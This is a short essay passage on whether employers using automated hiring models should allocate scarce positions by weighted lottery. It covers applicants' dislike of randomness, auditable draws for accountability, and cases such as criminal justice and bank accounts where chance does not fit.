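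Applicants may also dislike having their prospects depend on luck. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites 2024 research that found users strongly averse to any randomness in automated decisions. That aversion might depend on the alternative. An applicant who knew that the same model would otherwise reject them everywhere might prefer a random draw, while someone just above the cutoff would have good reason to oppose it.

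Chance can also make an institution less accountable, because an employer could reject someone for an unlawful reason and blame the draw. The employer could record who entered the lottery, their chances and the random numbers, so that an auditor could repeat the draw. It would have to keep this record away from other employers' hiring agents. A rejected applicant couldn't dispute an honest draw, but could dispute an error that had kept them out of it or lowered their chances. A lottery weighted by scores that are biased against a group will carry over some of the bias, so the employer still has to test the scores.

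Some decisions shouldn't depend on chance. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their argument for lotteries, because a court has to judge each defendant on the evidence and not against other defendants. The argument also depends on scarcity, so it doesn't apply to ordinary bank accounts, which a bank can offer to every eligible customer. A customer wrongly suspected of fraud needs the bank to check the evidence.
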